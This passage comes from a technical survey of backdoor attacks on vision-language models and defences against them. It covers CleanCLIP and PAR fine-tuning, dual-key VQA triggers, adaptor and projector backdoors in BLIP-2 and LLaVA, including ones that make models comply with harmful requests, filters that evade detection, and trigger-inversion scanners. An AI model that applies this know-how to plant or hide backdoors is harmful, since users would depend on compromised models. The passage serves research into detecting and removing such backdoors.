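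Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. The gradient for q contains the factor r, which is always 0 on clean pictures, so the gradient is 0 and q never changes. Training on clean pictures therefore leaves the network's response to the trigger in place, because that response never causes an error during training.

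The weight a is different because ordinary pictures use it too, so training on clean data can change it and weaken the backdoor. The trigger adds aq to the target's score, which is 6 if a = 2 and q = 3. Suppose the new task makes the content less useful for this score and training reduces a to 0.5. The trigger now adds only 1.5, even though q is still 3.

Real networks have millions of such weights, and it's hard to say in advance which effect will dominate. The toy model suggests that fine-tuning should erase more of the backdoor when the new task requires large changes in the features, and less when the task resembles the original training.

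Experiments on CLIP-style models fit this pattern. *CleanCLIP* compares three ways of fine-tuning poisoned models. Ordinary fine-tuning repeats the original image-caption training on 100,000 clean pairs. The CleanCLIP method uses the same number of pairs but adds a training task, described in the next paragraphs. Supervised fine-tuning trains the image encoder on 50,000 labelled photographs. The table gives the ASR.

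| Trigger | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | Supervised fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 99.94% | 99.8% | 10.46% | 0% |
| Faint noise over the whole picture | 99.45% | 99.0% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Slight warping | 99.17% | 98.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Patch on pictures whose captions already name the target | 83.58% | 70.12% | 11.08% | 0.17% |

Full fine-tuning is not a defence by itself. Ordinary fine-tuning changed every layer but left the first three backdoors almost intact. It repeated a task the model had already learned, so little in the training pushed its features to change.

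Supervised fine-tuning removed the backdoors almost completely. *CleanCLIP* attributes this to the encoder adapting to the new task and forgetting the false association. That is plausible, but the supervised runs also used a learning rate ten times higher than the others, so the comparison can't show whether the labels or the higher learning rate removed the backdoors. The amount of data seems to have mattered more for keeping the model useful than for erasing the backdoor. With 5,000 labelled pictures, the patch's ASR was already 0%, but accuracy was only about 12%, below the 19% the model had reached without any labels.

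Not every test of full fine-tuning uses such a small change of task. Jin and colleagues retrained whole encoders on tasks quite different from the original training, and earlier attacks designed to become active after fine-tuning often fell to an ASR of 1–3%. (Their own attack, a dormant backdoor that clean fine-tuning activates, reached up to 97%.)

Their results also show that the choice of measure can make an erased backdoor appear to have survived. On medical images with two classes, "tumour" and "no tumour", a latent backdoor aimed at "no tumour" had an ASR of 57% after full fine-tuning. That figure includes images the model would have labelled "no tumour" without the trigger. When Jin and colleagues counted only the tumour images that the trigger switched to "no tumour", the rate was 1.9%.

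### Fine-tuning CLIP to remove a backdoor

CleanCLIP tries to erase the backdoor without labels. It keeps the image-caption training and adds SimCLR's task of matching altered copies, applied to captions as well as pictures. Training on pictures and captions separately is meant to loosen the link a poisoned model has formed between the trigger and the target's captions. Both tasks are necessary. The matching task alone cut the ASR below 1% but also reduced accuracy from about 19% to between 11% and 13%, because the model began to lose the links between pictures and their captions.

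CleanCLIP and supervised fine-tuning both changed the embeddings as intended. In the backdoored model, adding the faint-noise trigger moved a picture's embedding by an average squared distance of 1.62, compared with 0.4 in a clean model. That distance fell to 0.57 after CleanCLIP and 0.71 after supervised fine-tuning. The trigger still moved embeddings somewhat further than in a clean model, but it no longer gathered them in a separate cluster.

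These models were weak classifiers, so a test on OpenAI's original CLIP is more informative. Poisoning it through further training gave an ASR of 94.6%. CleanCLIP lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 57% and reduced the ASR to 17%, so about one triggered picture in six still got the target label.

The method also needs a fair amount of clean data when the trigger is a patch. In the weaker models, the patch's ASR was 53% after fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs, 50% after 50,000, and about 10% after 100,000. The ASR for faint noise and warping, which are harder for a person to see, was 6% or less after 10,000 pairs.

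Later tests found that CleanCLIP works much less well on some models. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) pretrained models on 3 million and 6 million image-caption pairs. Some models learned only to match images with captions, and CleanCLIP removed their backdoors. Others also learned to match images and captions with altered copies of themselves, and even extensive tuning couldn't remove their backdoors without a significant loss of accuracy.

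A likely reason is that the second group had already been trained on CleanCLIP's extra exercise while learning the backdoor, so repeating it corrected little. An experiment in *CleanCLIP* is consistent with this: models trained on both exercises during pretraining on poisoned data still had an ASR of 88% to 99% for three of the four triggers. This is a problem for defenders because the extra exercise also makes models more accurate, which gives developers a good reason to use it.

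The choice of trigger also affects whether a backdoor survives. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) replaced the random noise of the usual test triggers with regular patterns. It also proposed another fine-tuning method, PAR, and compared the two methods on versions of CLIP with different image encoders. Before cleaning, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 85% in all but one case.

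| Trigger | CleanCLIP, ResNet-50 | PAR, ResNet-50 | CleanCLIP, ViT-B/32 | PAR, ViT-B/32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch, random noise | 14.5% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Patch, regular pattern | 62.3% | 42.4% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Overlay, random noise | 19.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Overlay, regular patterns (three tested) | 42.4–61.8% | 0.1–18.1% | 15.2–91.4% | 0.1–37.3% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that CleanCLIP does well against random-noise triggers because the altered copies it trains on contain similar distortions. They tested this by adding one of their regular patterns to the alterations. CleanCLIP then removed a backdoor that used this pattern but still failed on one that used a different pattern. Its earlier success therefore seems to have come partly from alterations that happened to resemble the test triggers. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't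 choose alterations to match it.

PAR ("perturb and recover") pushes the model's embeddings of clean pictures and captions away from those of the poisoned model, while the usual image-caption training restores the match between pictures and captions. The push stops once the average squared distance from the old embeddings exceeds 2.15. For vectors of length 1, that is a cosine similarity of about −0.08, so a picture's new embedding is roughly at right angles to its old one.

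A model can still work after such a change because CLIP classifies by comparing images with captions, and rotating all the embeddings together would leave every comparison the same. A pure rotation would also preserve the backdoor, so distance alone can't explain why the backdoor is erased. More probably, the network has to relearn much of its matching from clean pairs, and nothing in those pairs teaches it to respond to the trigger again. The shared weight in the toy model has the same effect, but here the change is deliberate.

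PAR did better than CleanCLIP on every trigger in the table at about the same accuracy, but it left some backdoors partly working. A stronger cleaning run on ViT-B/32, with 500,000 computer-generated pairs, cut the ASR of the regular patch to 3.7% but lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 48.0%.

Attackers can also prepare for this kind of defence. *CleanerCLIP* (2024) states that existing fine-tuning defences fail against a covert attack called BadCLIP. In tests by Singh and colleagues, BadCLIP still had an ASR of 40.1% on ResNet-50 and 19.6% on ViT-B/32 after CleanCLIP was applied.

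All of these researchers knew the trigger and could measure the ASR after cleaning. A user who doesn't know it can measure only clean accuracy, which is much the same whether or not fine-tuning has removed the backdoor. Verma and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

### Models that control robots

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Users normally fine-tune such a model on demonstrations of their own tasks. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) used LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, to test whether backdoors survive this fine-tuning.

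Their ASR measures how far the trigger makes the robot fail, with a deduction if the model also performs worse without the trigger:

ASR = (1 − success with trigger / clean model's success with trigger) × (success without trigger / clean model's success without trigger)

For an earlier attack called BadVLA, the robot completed 54.0% of one group of tasks with the trigger present and 92.4% without it. A clean model completed 96.2% with the trigger and 96.9% without it. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore (1 − 54.0/96.2) × (92.4/96.9), or about 42%. A high ASR means that the robot fails when the trigger is present, but not necessarily that it makes a movement the attacker chose.

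Averaged over four groups of tasks, BadVLA kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 31.7% after clean fine-tuning, and two other earlier attacks kept 7.8% and 27.4%. BadVLA was at a disadvantage in this test because it assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. A newer attack by Zhou and colleagues kept 95.3% on the same tasks, so the low figures for the earlier attacks are due more to the attacks themselves than to the ability of clean data to erase a backdoor.

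## How do backdoors work in models that answer questions about images?

The first question-answering models that researchers backdoored had a clean frozen component, which made the attack harder, whereas in most of the cases so far the frozen component helped the attacker because it contained the backdoor.

Those models follow a two-stage design that was standard around 2021. First, an object detector draws boxes around image regions and predicts what each one contains. It keeps the 36 highest-scoring regions and passes on a list of numbers for each, similar to an embedding. A second network then combines these lists with the question, giving more weight to the regions relevant to it, and picks an answer from a fixed set.

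Developers usually download the detector and never retrain it, so its output for a given picture never changes and they can compute it once and reuse it.

*Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who supplies only the second network. The first network, the detector, comes from a trusted source, and neither the attacker nor the customer can change it. Anything the attacker hides in a picture can therefore reach the second network only through the output of a detector that wasn't trained to detect it.

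### A trigger in two parts

A dual-key backdoor uses two triggers, a word in the question and a small patch in the picture. When both are present, and only then, the model is meant to give one fixed answer, such as "wallet", regardless of what the picture shows or the user asks.

Requiring both a word in the question and a patch in the picture makes a user less likely to set off the backdoor by accident. Suppose that one question in 1,000 contains the word and one picture in 10,000 contains something like the patch. If the two are independent, they occur together once in 10 million uses. Requiring both also defeats a search through pictures alone, so TIJO, a scanner described later, searches for the word and the patch together.

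Walmer and colleagues also measured how often each key worked alone, because the attack success rate (ASR) with both keys can't show whether a backdoor needs both. They counted an attack as successful only if the target answer matched none of the ten answers people gave to the question.

### Why models learn the word more easily than the patch

The trigger word reaches the second network intact because the same word always produces the same input. But if none of the 36 regions covers the patch, the second network receives little or no trace of it. Walmer and colleagues found that one detector often produced no new region for patches of a single colour. When it did produce one, its labels were inconsistent, and it sometimes labelled a blue patch as a blue sign and a magenta patch as a lit screen.

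The experiments compared these plain patches with patches tuned so that the detector registers them reliably. The attacker poisoned 1% of the training data, and each figure is an average over eight models.

| Patch | ASR, both keys | ASR, question word alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single colour (five tested) | up to 80.1% | almost 30% on average |
| Tuned to the detector, best of five | 98.3% | 1.1% |
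| Tuned to the detector, the other four | 89% or more | 11% or less |

The patch alone set off the backdoor less than 0.3% of the time. With plain patches, the models learned something between a dual-key backdoor and an ordinary text backdoor, and poisoning less of the data made them rely more on the trigger word. For the best plain patch, cutting the poisoned share to 0.1% lowered the attack success rate with both keys from 78.5% to 66.7% but raised the rate for the word alone from 22.7% to 45.1%. The best tuned patch still reached 91.1% with both keys and only 1.3% with the word alone.

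Distortion by the detector is only part of the explanation. The poisoned data included examples that paired just one key, the patch or the word, with the correct answer, so that the network would learn to require both. When Walmer and colleagues left those examples out, the word alone triggered the backdoor 100% of the time in models trained with the plain patch and 98.2% of the time in models trained with the tuned one. The network ignored the tuned patch even though it came through the detector clearly, because the word was enough to predict the target and nothing in training pushed the network to use the patch as well. The quality of the patch's signal therefore matters only when training gives the network an incentive to use it.

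Those failed dual-key models had an attack success rate (ASR) of practically 100% when both keys were present. A researcher who reported only that number would have mistaken a backdoor triggered by a single word of text for a dual-key one.

### The TrojVQA collection

Walmer and colleagues released TrojVQA, a collection of 840 question-answering models for testing defenses. It covers four detectors and ten designs for the second network. The collection has 240 clean models, 240 with dual-key backdoors and 360 with single-key backdoors.

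Walmer and colleagues used the collection for a simple test of whether backdoors leave detectable traces in a model's weights. For each group of backdoored models, they trained small classifiers to tell backdoored models from clean ones by the sizes of the weights in the last layer. The table gives the AUC of the best classifier, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Type of backdoor | Models | Average ASR | AUC of weight test |
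| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dual-key, plain patch | 120 | 77.2% | 0.54 |
| Dual-key, tuned patch | 120 | 91.8% | 0.60 |
| Plain patch only | 120 | 58.6% | 0.53 |
| Tuned patch only | 120 | 89.0% | 0.58 |
| Question word only | 120 | 100% | 0.61 |

The test was barely better than guessing for every type, including the question-word backdoors that always worked. When measured for each network design separately, the AUC ranged from 0.5 to 1.0, so some designs may store backdoors in more visible ways. But each of those results comes from about a dozen backdoored models and as many clean ones, which is too few to conclude much.

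The table also shows that plain patches worked less often as the only trigger (58.6%) than as half of a dual-key trigger (77.2%). This is probably because many of the dual-key models were responding partly to the word.

More capable networks were better at learning to require both keys. With the same detector and tuned patches, the smallest network answered 60.7% of ordinary questions correctly when clean, and its backdoored versions responded to the word alone 12.2% of the time. For one of the largest networks, the figures were 65.5% and 7.2%. The ASR with both keys was about 88% for both networks. Walmer and colleagues conclude that more complex models are more vulnerable to dual-key attacks, which fits Carlini and Terzis's earlier finding that larger CLIP-style models were easier to backdoor. The attack also worked better with more complex detectors, except for the most complex one, where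 it worked less well.

### Models that write their answers

Newer vision-language models, such as BLIP-2 and LLaVA, connect an image encoder to a language model through a projector (also called an adaptor), without a detector that chooses 36 regions. The projector converts the image embeddings into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then processes these vectors and the question as one sequence and generates an answer.

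It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer | picture, question) = Π P(token t | earlier tokens, picture, question)

A backdoor changes these probabilities when the trigger is present, but it doesn't have to change all of them much. Once a model has written "I'm sorry, but", a refusal is likely to follow even without further help from the trigger.

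Free text also gives the attacker more choice of target. An attacker could only make the older models pick a wrong answer from a set, but can make a generative model give a correct answer with the attacker's sentence inside it. Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) built such a backdoor in *TrojVLM* by changing only the adaptor in BLIP-2. When a picture contained the trigger, the model inserted a chosen word, sentence or web address into its answer. They define ASR as the share of answers that contain the exact target text. To check that the rest of the answer was still right, they deleted the target text and compared the remainder with human answers, which gave a "VQA score".

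TrojVLM assumes that the attacker has the model's training data. A second attack, VLOOD, doesn't need that data. In *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used it to plant a backdoor with a few thousand public examples from a different dataset. Both papers tested BLIP-2 on the same two sets of questions. The ranges for TrojVLM cover its three kinds of target text.

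| | TrojVLM, OK-VQA | VLOOD, OK-VQA | TrojVLM, VQAv2 | VLOOD, VQAv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASR | 97.5–98.4% | 97.7% | 99.5–99.7% | 98.3% |
| VQA score, clean model | 45.0 | 45.0 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| VQA score, ordinary pictures | 43.4–43.5 | 39.4 | 65.5–66.7 | 60.9 |
| VQA score, triggered pictures | 43.7–45.7 | 43.1 | 65.4–66.2 | 56.6 |

Both backdoors worked nearly every time, but VLOOD lowered the model's score on ordinary pictures by more than five points in both tests. It also inserted the target text into 2.1% of ordinary answers on OK-VQA and 0.7% on VQAv2. The drop in score was specific to answering questions, since captions written by the same kind of model stayed close in quality to the clean model's.

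### Tampering with one part at a time

TrojVLM leaves the encoder and the language model untouched, while the attack by Liu and Zhang in the previous section changed only the encoder. *BackdoorVLM* allows a more direct comparison because it varied which parts of the model training could change, but kept the same patch, share of poisoned data and model (LLaVA-1.5, an open model with about 7 billion parameters). The table gives the ASR for five kinds of target.

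| What the trigger makes the model do | Encoder only | Language model only | Language model and projector | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse to answer | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Add a fixed phrase | 86.8% | 91.6% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Comply with harmful requests | 97.1% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 99.7% |
| Call one object by another's name | 41.4% | 64.0% | 64.8% | 77.1% |
| Describe the attacker's picture instead | 85.6% | 45.7% | 59.5% | 98.4% |

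Altering either the encoder or the language model was enough to produce a refusal. For the last two targets, it mattered more which part the attacker could change. Altering the encoder worked better for making the model describe a different picture, while altering the language model worked better for swapping one object's name for another. This is roughly as expected, since the encoder supplies the content of the picture and the language model chooses the words.

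Altering the projector alone can also be enough to plant a backdoor, although it is by far the smallest of the three parts. *ProjLens* (2026) reports backdoors planted this way in LLaVA-1.5, with an ASR between 82.0% and 98.3% for four kinds of target. Refusal backdoors with small, local triggers failed, with ASRs of 1.5% and 7.65%. Three of the four successful backdoors left the model's general abilities largely intact. The fourth, which made the model comply with harmful requests, lowered its score from 80.2% to 62.5% on a test of recognising which objects are in a picture.

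*ProjLens* also offers an account of how the altered projector works. The part of the weight change that matters most for the backdoor is simple, and its effect is roughly

shift(x) = s (u·x) v

where x is the list of numbers entering the layer, u and v are fixed directions of length 1, and s is a fixed strength. Every picture's vectors move in the same direction v, towards the target output, but the distance depends on u·x, which tends to grow with the length of x. The trigger changes that length. Suppose that s is 2 and that the model refuses to answer once the shift passes 5. An ordinary picture with u·x = 2 moves by 4 and gets a normal answer. The same picture with the trigger might have u·x = 4, in which case it moves by 8 and gets a refusal.

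If this account is right, ordinary pictures should also move part of the way towards the target, and the measurements are consistent with this. The backdoored model practically never refused to answer questions about ordinary pictures, but the probability of its producing the refusal text rose from 13.3% to 50.9% on a normalised scale. This change doesn't show up in an ASR measured on finished answers. A defender could look for it, but would first have to guess the target text.

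A user who checks one part of the model learns little about the others. For example, confirming that the encoder is identical to the official release rules out tampering in the encoder but not in the other two parts.

### Text still outweighs pictures

Generative models have no detector to discard the patch, but they still learn the two halves of a dual trigger unequally. *BackdoorVLM* tests dual triggers on LLaVA-1.5 and on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. The next table shows refusal backdoors with 1% of the data poisoned, before and after adding examples that pair only one half of the trigger with a normal answer.

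| Model and patch | Text alone, before | Both, before | Text alone, after | Both, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5, plain patch | 100.0% | 100.0% | 79.1% | 81.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, tuned patch | 100.0% | 100.0% | 9.3% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, plain patch | 99.8% | 100.0% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, tuned patch | 100.0% | 100.0% | 5.8% | 98.4% |

The patch alone had an ASR of 0% in all of these cases. The results closely resemble those of Walmer and colleagues. Every model trained without the one-key examples learned a backdoor that the text alone could trigger. When the training data included those examples, three of the four models learned to depend on both halves of the trigger, and the exception used a plain patch. In these experiments, the patch again had to pass through a frozen encoder that had not been trained to recognise it.

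Text had less influence when the target depended on what was in the picture. For backdoors that made LLaVA-1.5 call a car a banana, one dual trigger worked 62.5% of the time, compared with 47.7% for its text alone and 8.3% for its patch alone. In this case, the model had learned some connection between the text and the patch even without the extra examples.

The preference for text partly reflects how quickly a model learns each kind of trigger. With 1% of the data poisoned, a text trigger alone made LLaVA-1.5 refuse 100% of the time, while a small patch alone never did. With 5% poisoned and the same parts of the model trained, the patch caused refusals 99.3% of the time. A different visual trigger, a faint image laid over the whole picture, reached 97.3% with only 1% poisoned, perhaps because it affects many more of the encoder's outputs than a patch does.

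In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a specially altered picture can activate a backdoor planted only through text, because the language model receives words and pictures in one shared space. A visual trigger can also be part of the original picture. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used the presence of an ordinary object as the trigger, which leaves no added patch or noise for a defender to find.

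### Catching the attacks by their output

Many older defences assume the model is a classifier. In the VLOOD paper, Lyu and colleagues tested two that are meant to filter poisoned examples out of training data. One of them, Beatrix, checks each class label for unusual activity inside the network, but a model that writes captions has no classes, and Beatrix found only 3.57% of the poisoned examples. The attack success rate stayed at 99.9% after either filter, and Lyu and colleagues describe their attack as highly resistant to existing defences.

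Two years later, *Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) argued that researchers had greatly overestimated how stealthy such attacks were. The paper adapted two other defences, both of which exploit the attacks' use of the same target text every time.

STRIP-P checks an incoming picture by making five altered copies, mixing clean pictures into them, and comparing what the model writes about each copy. The outputs differ for an ordinary picture, while a strong trigger keeps producing the same target. STRIP-P measures each output's perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and treats the picture as suspicious if the perplexity hardly varies. It separated nearly all triggered pictures from clean ones for two earlier attacks, AnyDoor and Shadowcast.

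ONION-R checks the answer instead. It gives each word the score

score = perplexity of the sentence − perplexity without that word

If a sentence has a perplexity of 80 and deleting one word lowers it to 30, that word scores 50 and probably doesn't belong. An inserted phrase of several words is harder to detect, because deleting one word leaves the rest of the phrase in place. ONION-R therefore repeats the process until the scores look like those of an ordinary sentence. It reduced the attack success rate of TrojVLM from 98.2% to 1.8% and that of VLOOD from 93.2% to 2.9%.

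These results show that some defenses do work, contrary to the earlier impression, but the attacks were easy for this filter to catch because the inserted text was typically a phrase like "bad model with backdoor injection", which would look odd in any caption. An advertising slogan or a plausible false detail would presumably be harder to remove. Both checks also leave the backdoor in place, and a later section covers repairing the model.

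Tran and Nguyen then built an attack, also called Phantasia, whose false answers vary with the picture. On a model called BLIP, its ASR was 55.2% on VQAv2 and 73.1% on OK-VQA. These figures aren't directly comparable with TrojVLM's higher ones, because they measure how similar the answers are to the ones the attacker wanted, not whether they contain an exact phrase. When Tran and Nguyen adapted TrojVLM and VLOOD to the same goal, those attacks scored slightly lower than Phantasia, at 52.0% and 54.6% on VQAv2.

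ONION-R removed nothing from Phantasia's answers because they read like normal sentences. STRIP-P detected the attack when the false answers were the wrong kind for the task, but missed it when they were the kind a user would expect.

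## How does trigger inversion work, and why does it look for small triggers?

Unlike STRIP-P and ONION-R, a scanner has no triggered input to examine, so it has to work out what a trigger would look like. Most methods for this build on a search that *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced for classifiers with a fixed list of labels.

Trigger inversion relies on the idea that a backdoor acts as a shortcut. Making a clean model label every picture "truck" normally takes a large change to each picture. If the model has a backdoor for "truck", adding the trigger is enough whatever the picture shows, so the smallest change that works can't be larger than the trigger. A scanner can estimate this smallest change for every label and check whether one label needs an unusually small change.

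### Searching for one label's trigger

Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger with two grids of numbers. The pattern Δ gives a colour for each pixel. The mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the original. The stamped picture is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. Suppose a pixel has brightness 200 and the pattern has 40 at that point. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel at 200, a value of 1 changes it to 40, and a value of 0.25 gives 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160. An attacker's patch normally uses only 0 and 1, but the values in between let the search improve the mask in small steps.

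To test a label t, the scanner looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss = ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁

over a set of clean pictures. Here f(x′) is the model's output for the stamped picture, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives t a high probability. The L1 norm ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, and λ sets how heavily size counts against a trigger. The procedure resembles training, except that the model's weights stay fixed and the gradient changes the mask and pattern instead.

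A larger λ makes the search favor smaller triggers. Suppose one candidate replaces 16 pixels and has a cross-entropy of 0.05, while another replaces 300 pixels and has a cross-entropy of 0.01. With λ = 0.001, their losses are 0.066 and 0.31, so the small one scores better. With λ = 0.0001, they are about 0.052 and 0.040, so the large one does. Neural Cleanse therefore adjusts λ during the search so that the candidate still sends more than 99% of the pictures to the label. According to *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023), λ starts low so that the search can find a trigger that works, then rises to make it smaller.

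### Comparing the labels

The scanner repeats the search for every label and compares the resulting norms. Suppose a model with ten labels gives norms of 30, 98, 101, 105, 110, 112, 115, 118, 120 and 124. The median is 111. The distances from the median are 81, 13, 10, 6, 1, 1, 4, 7, 9 and 13, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 8. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of the smallest norm is

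81 / (1.4826 × 8) ≈ 6.8

The cut-off is 2, so the scanner flags this label and reports the model as backdoored. The label with norm 98 has an index of only 1.1. The scanner ignores unusually large norms, since they belong to labels that are hard to reach.

Medians work well here because a very small norm barely affects them. The standard deviation of these ten norms is about 27, mostly because of the suspicious label's norm of 30, so that label is only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean.

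Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had an index above 3 and every clean one had an index below 2, which is a clear separation, though on a small sample. The scanner was less precise at identifying the target label. In a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right one and 23 others. The test also compares labels with one another, so multiple backdoors in a model can make each other harder to detect. In a traffic-sign model with 43 labels, the test became unreliable once more than eight labels had backdoors, although the search still recovered their triggers.

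The recovered triggers worked at least 97.5% of the time, but they were often much smaller than the originals. The next table gives the L1 norms of the masks. The last two models in the table came from a different attack, whose trigger is designed to activate particular neurons strongly.

| Model | Attacker's trigger | Recovered trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.00 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 |
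| Faces (1,283 people) | 25 | 22.79 |
| Faces (65 people) | 576 | 171.11 |
| Faces, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.24 |

In the first four models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it, but in the last two it appeared elsewhere and looked different. Wang and colleagues say the differences arise because a model may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and because the size penalty removes any pixels the backdoor doesn't need. A recovered trigger is therefore evidence of what activates the backdoor, but it may not look much like the trigger the attacker used.

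### Why size matters

Without the size penalty, the search would find a trigger for every label of every model, whether or not the model has a backdoor. If all the mask values are 1, the pattern completely replaces the original picture, so x′ is just the pattern. If that pattern is a photograph of a truck, any accurate classifier will label x′ "truck". Less extreme changes can also work. Cheng and colleagues point out that pasting a cat onto any picture will probably make a model label it "cat".

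A working trigger is therefore evidence of tampering only if it is also small. This relies on the sparsity assumption, which is that a real trigger changes only a small part of the input. Reese and colleagues add that inversion assumes the trigger is consistent, so that one change works across many pictures. The usual argument for sparsity is that attackers don't want people to notice the trigger, but that is a guess about what attackers will choose, and a backdoor doesn't require a small trigger.

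Wang and colleagues tested the assumption that triggers are small by enlarging a white square on traffic signs. Once the square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture, the norm of the recovered trigger was no longer distinguishable from those of the clean labels. The limit was about 18% for handwritten digits, which have only ten labels, but the scanner found triggers covering up to 39% of the picture in the face recogniser with 1,283 labels. They explain that when a model has more labels, it takes a larger change to make it assign every picture to a clean label, so a larger backdoor trigger still stands out.

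### Counting pixels and checking shapes

The L1 norm is a stand-in for the number of changed pixels (the L0 norm). The two are equal when every mask value is 0 or 1. But a mask that fully replaces 16 pixels and a mask that has a value of 0.016 at each of 1,000 pixels both have an L1 norm of 16, so Neural Cleanse gives them the same penalty.

Minimising the count directly is difficult because it doesn't change smoothly. Lowering a mask value from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the L1 norm by 0.1 but leaves the count the same, so the search has no gradient to follow. One compromise is to replace each mask value with a curve that rises quickly from 0 and levels off near 1, such as tanh(100m). For the two masks above, the totals become 16 and about 922, much closer to the real counts. But the curve is almost flat for pixels that have already changed a lot, so its gradient gives little guidance on whether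 to remove them.

*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduces DualTanh, a method that drops the mask and directly minimises the changes to individual pixels. Its triggers needed fewer pixels and worked more often than those of mask-based methods. An experiment in the paper's supplement shows that many faint changes can't simply replace a few strong ones. On CIFAR-10, a universal perturbation spread over the whole picture fooled a model up to 60% of the time, but keeping only its 200 largest changes reduced its success to nearly zero.

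Two triggers with the same number of pixels can also have very different shapes, such as one 4 × 4 square and sixteen separate dots. The square looks more like something an attacker would stick on an object, but neither norm distinguishes between them. TopoTrigger, a method Reese and colleagues describe, adds a penalty for the number of disconnected pieces, using a branch of mathematics called persistent homology. The penalty is a topological prior, an assumption about the trigger's shape that steers the search towards compact patches.

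TopoTrigger also runs the search several times and rewards candidates that differ from earlier ones, in case the first is not the attacker's trigger. It evaluates the candidates with a classifier rather than a fixed size cut-off. The classifier is trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, and it uses each candidate's shape, colour and success at changing labels. Its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of training models, which suggests that the method works best for a defender who has many example models.

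### Deciding which labels to search

Running a separate search for each label is slow. For the face recogniser, each search took 14.6 seconds on average, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels, and Wang and colleagues estimate up to 17 days for more complicated models. A scanner needs even more searches if a trigger may affect only one class, such as stop signs. For a model with N labels, it needs N searches for triggers that work on every class and N(N − 1) for triggers that turn one class into another, or N² in total. That is 529 searches for 23 labels and a million for ImageNet's 1,000.

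A scanner can save time by running every search briefly, then finishing only those with the smallest triggers. This cut the time for the face recogniser by 75% and still found the backdoor. But Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, found early results unreliable on models from TrojAI. After a brief search, the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60–70% of the backdoored models they sampled.

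Their method, K-Arm, keeps revising its choice of which option to search. Its name comes from the problem of a gambler who must decide which slot machine to play next based on past winnings. K-Arm searches every option for two rounds, then continues with one option at a time. In 70% of rounds it picks the option with the best score, which depends on how small the option's trigger is and how quickly it has been shrinking. In the other 30% it picks at random. Triggers for clean labels tend to stop shrinking, and other options then score better. By the end, the true target had the smallest trigger in about 90% of the sampled models.

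K-Arm also has two optional checks, one of which, pre-screening, uses the model's outputs on clean pictures to skip unlikely labels. Training on mislabelled pictures tends to raise the target label's score even when the trigger is absent, so a label that rarely scores highly is unlikely to be the target. On ImageNet models, pre-screening reduced the list from 1,000 labels to 20.

The symmetry check helps K-Arm distinguish a backdoor from two classes that look alike. If a few cat-like pixels make a model classify a dog as a cat, a few dog-like pixels will probably make it classify a cat as a dog. A backdoor usually works in only one direction, so K-Arm searches for a trigger in both directions and rates a backdoor as more likely when one is much easier to find than the other. The table compares versions of K-Arm on three sets of TrojAI models, in which all the backdoored models had patch triggers.

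| Version | AUC, round 2 | AUC, round 3 | AUC, round 4 | Average time per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-Arm alone | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1,773 seconds |
| With pre-screening | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.79 | about 140 seconds |
| With pre-screening and symmetry | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 278 seconds |

Pre-screening mostly saved time, while the symmetry check accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. Neural Cleanse took more than 30,000 seconds per model in these rounds. In round 1, where it could finish, its AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.90 for K-Arm. Shen and colleagues attribute part of that gap to Neural Cleanse searching clean labels so thoroughly that it finds small natural features that behave like triggers, so extra searching can make a scanner less accurate.

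Another way to save time is to leave the label out of the search. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) looks for a small patch that makes the model's outputs for different pictures nearly identical, whatever that shared output is, so it needs one search instead of N. A search that doesn't depend on labels is also a natural starting point for scanning encoders, the task that DECREE, covered in the next section, was built for.

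### Searching for words

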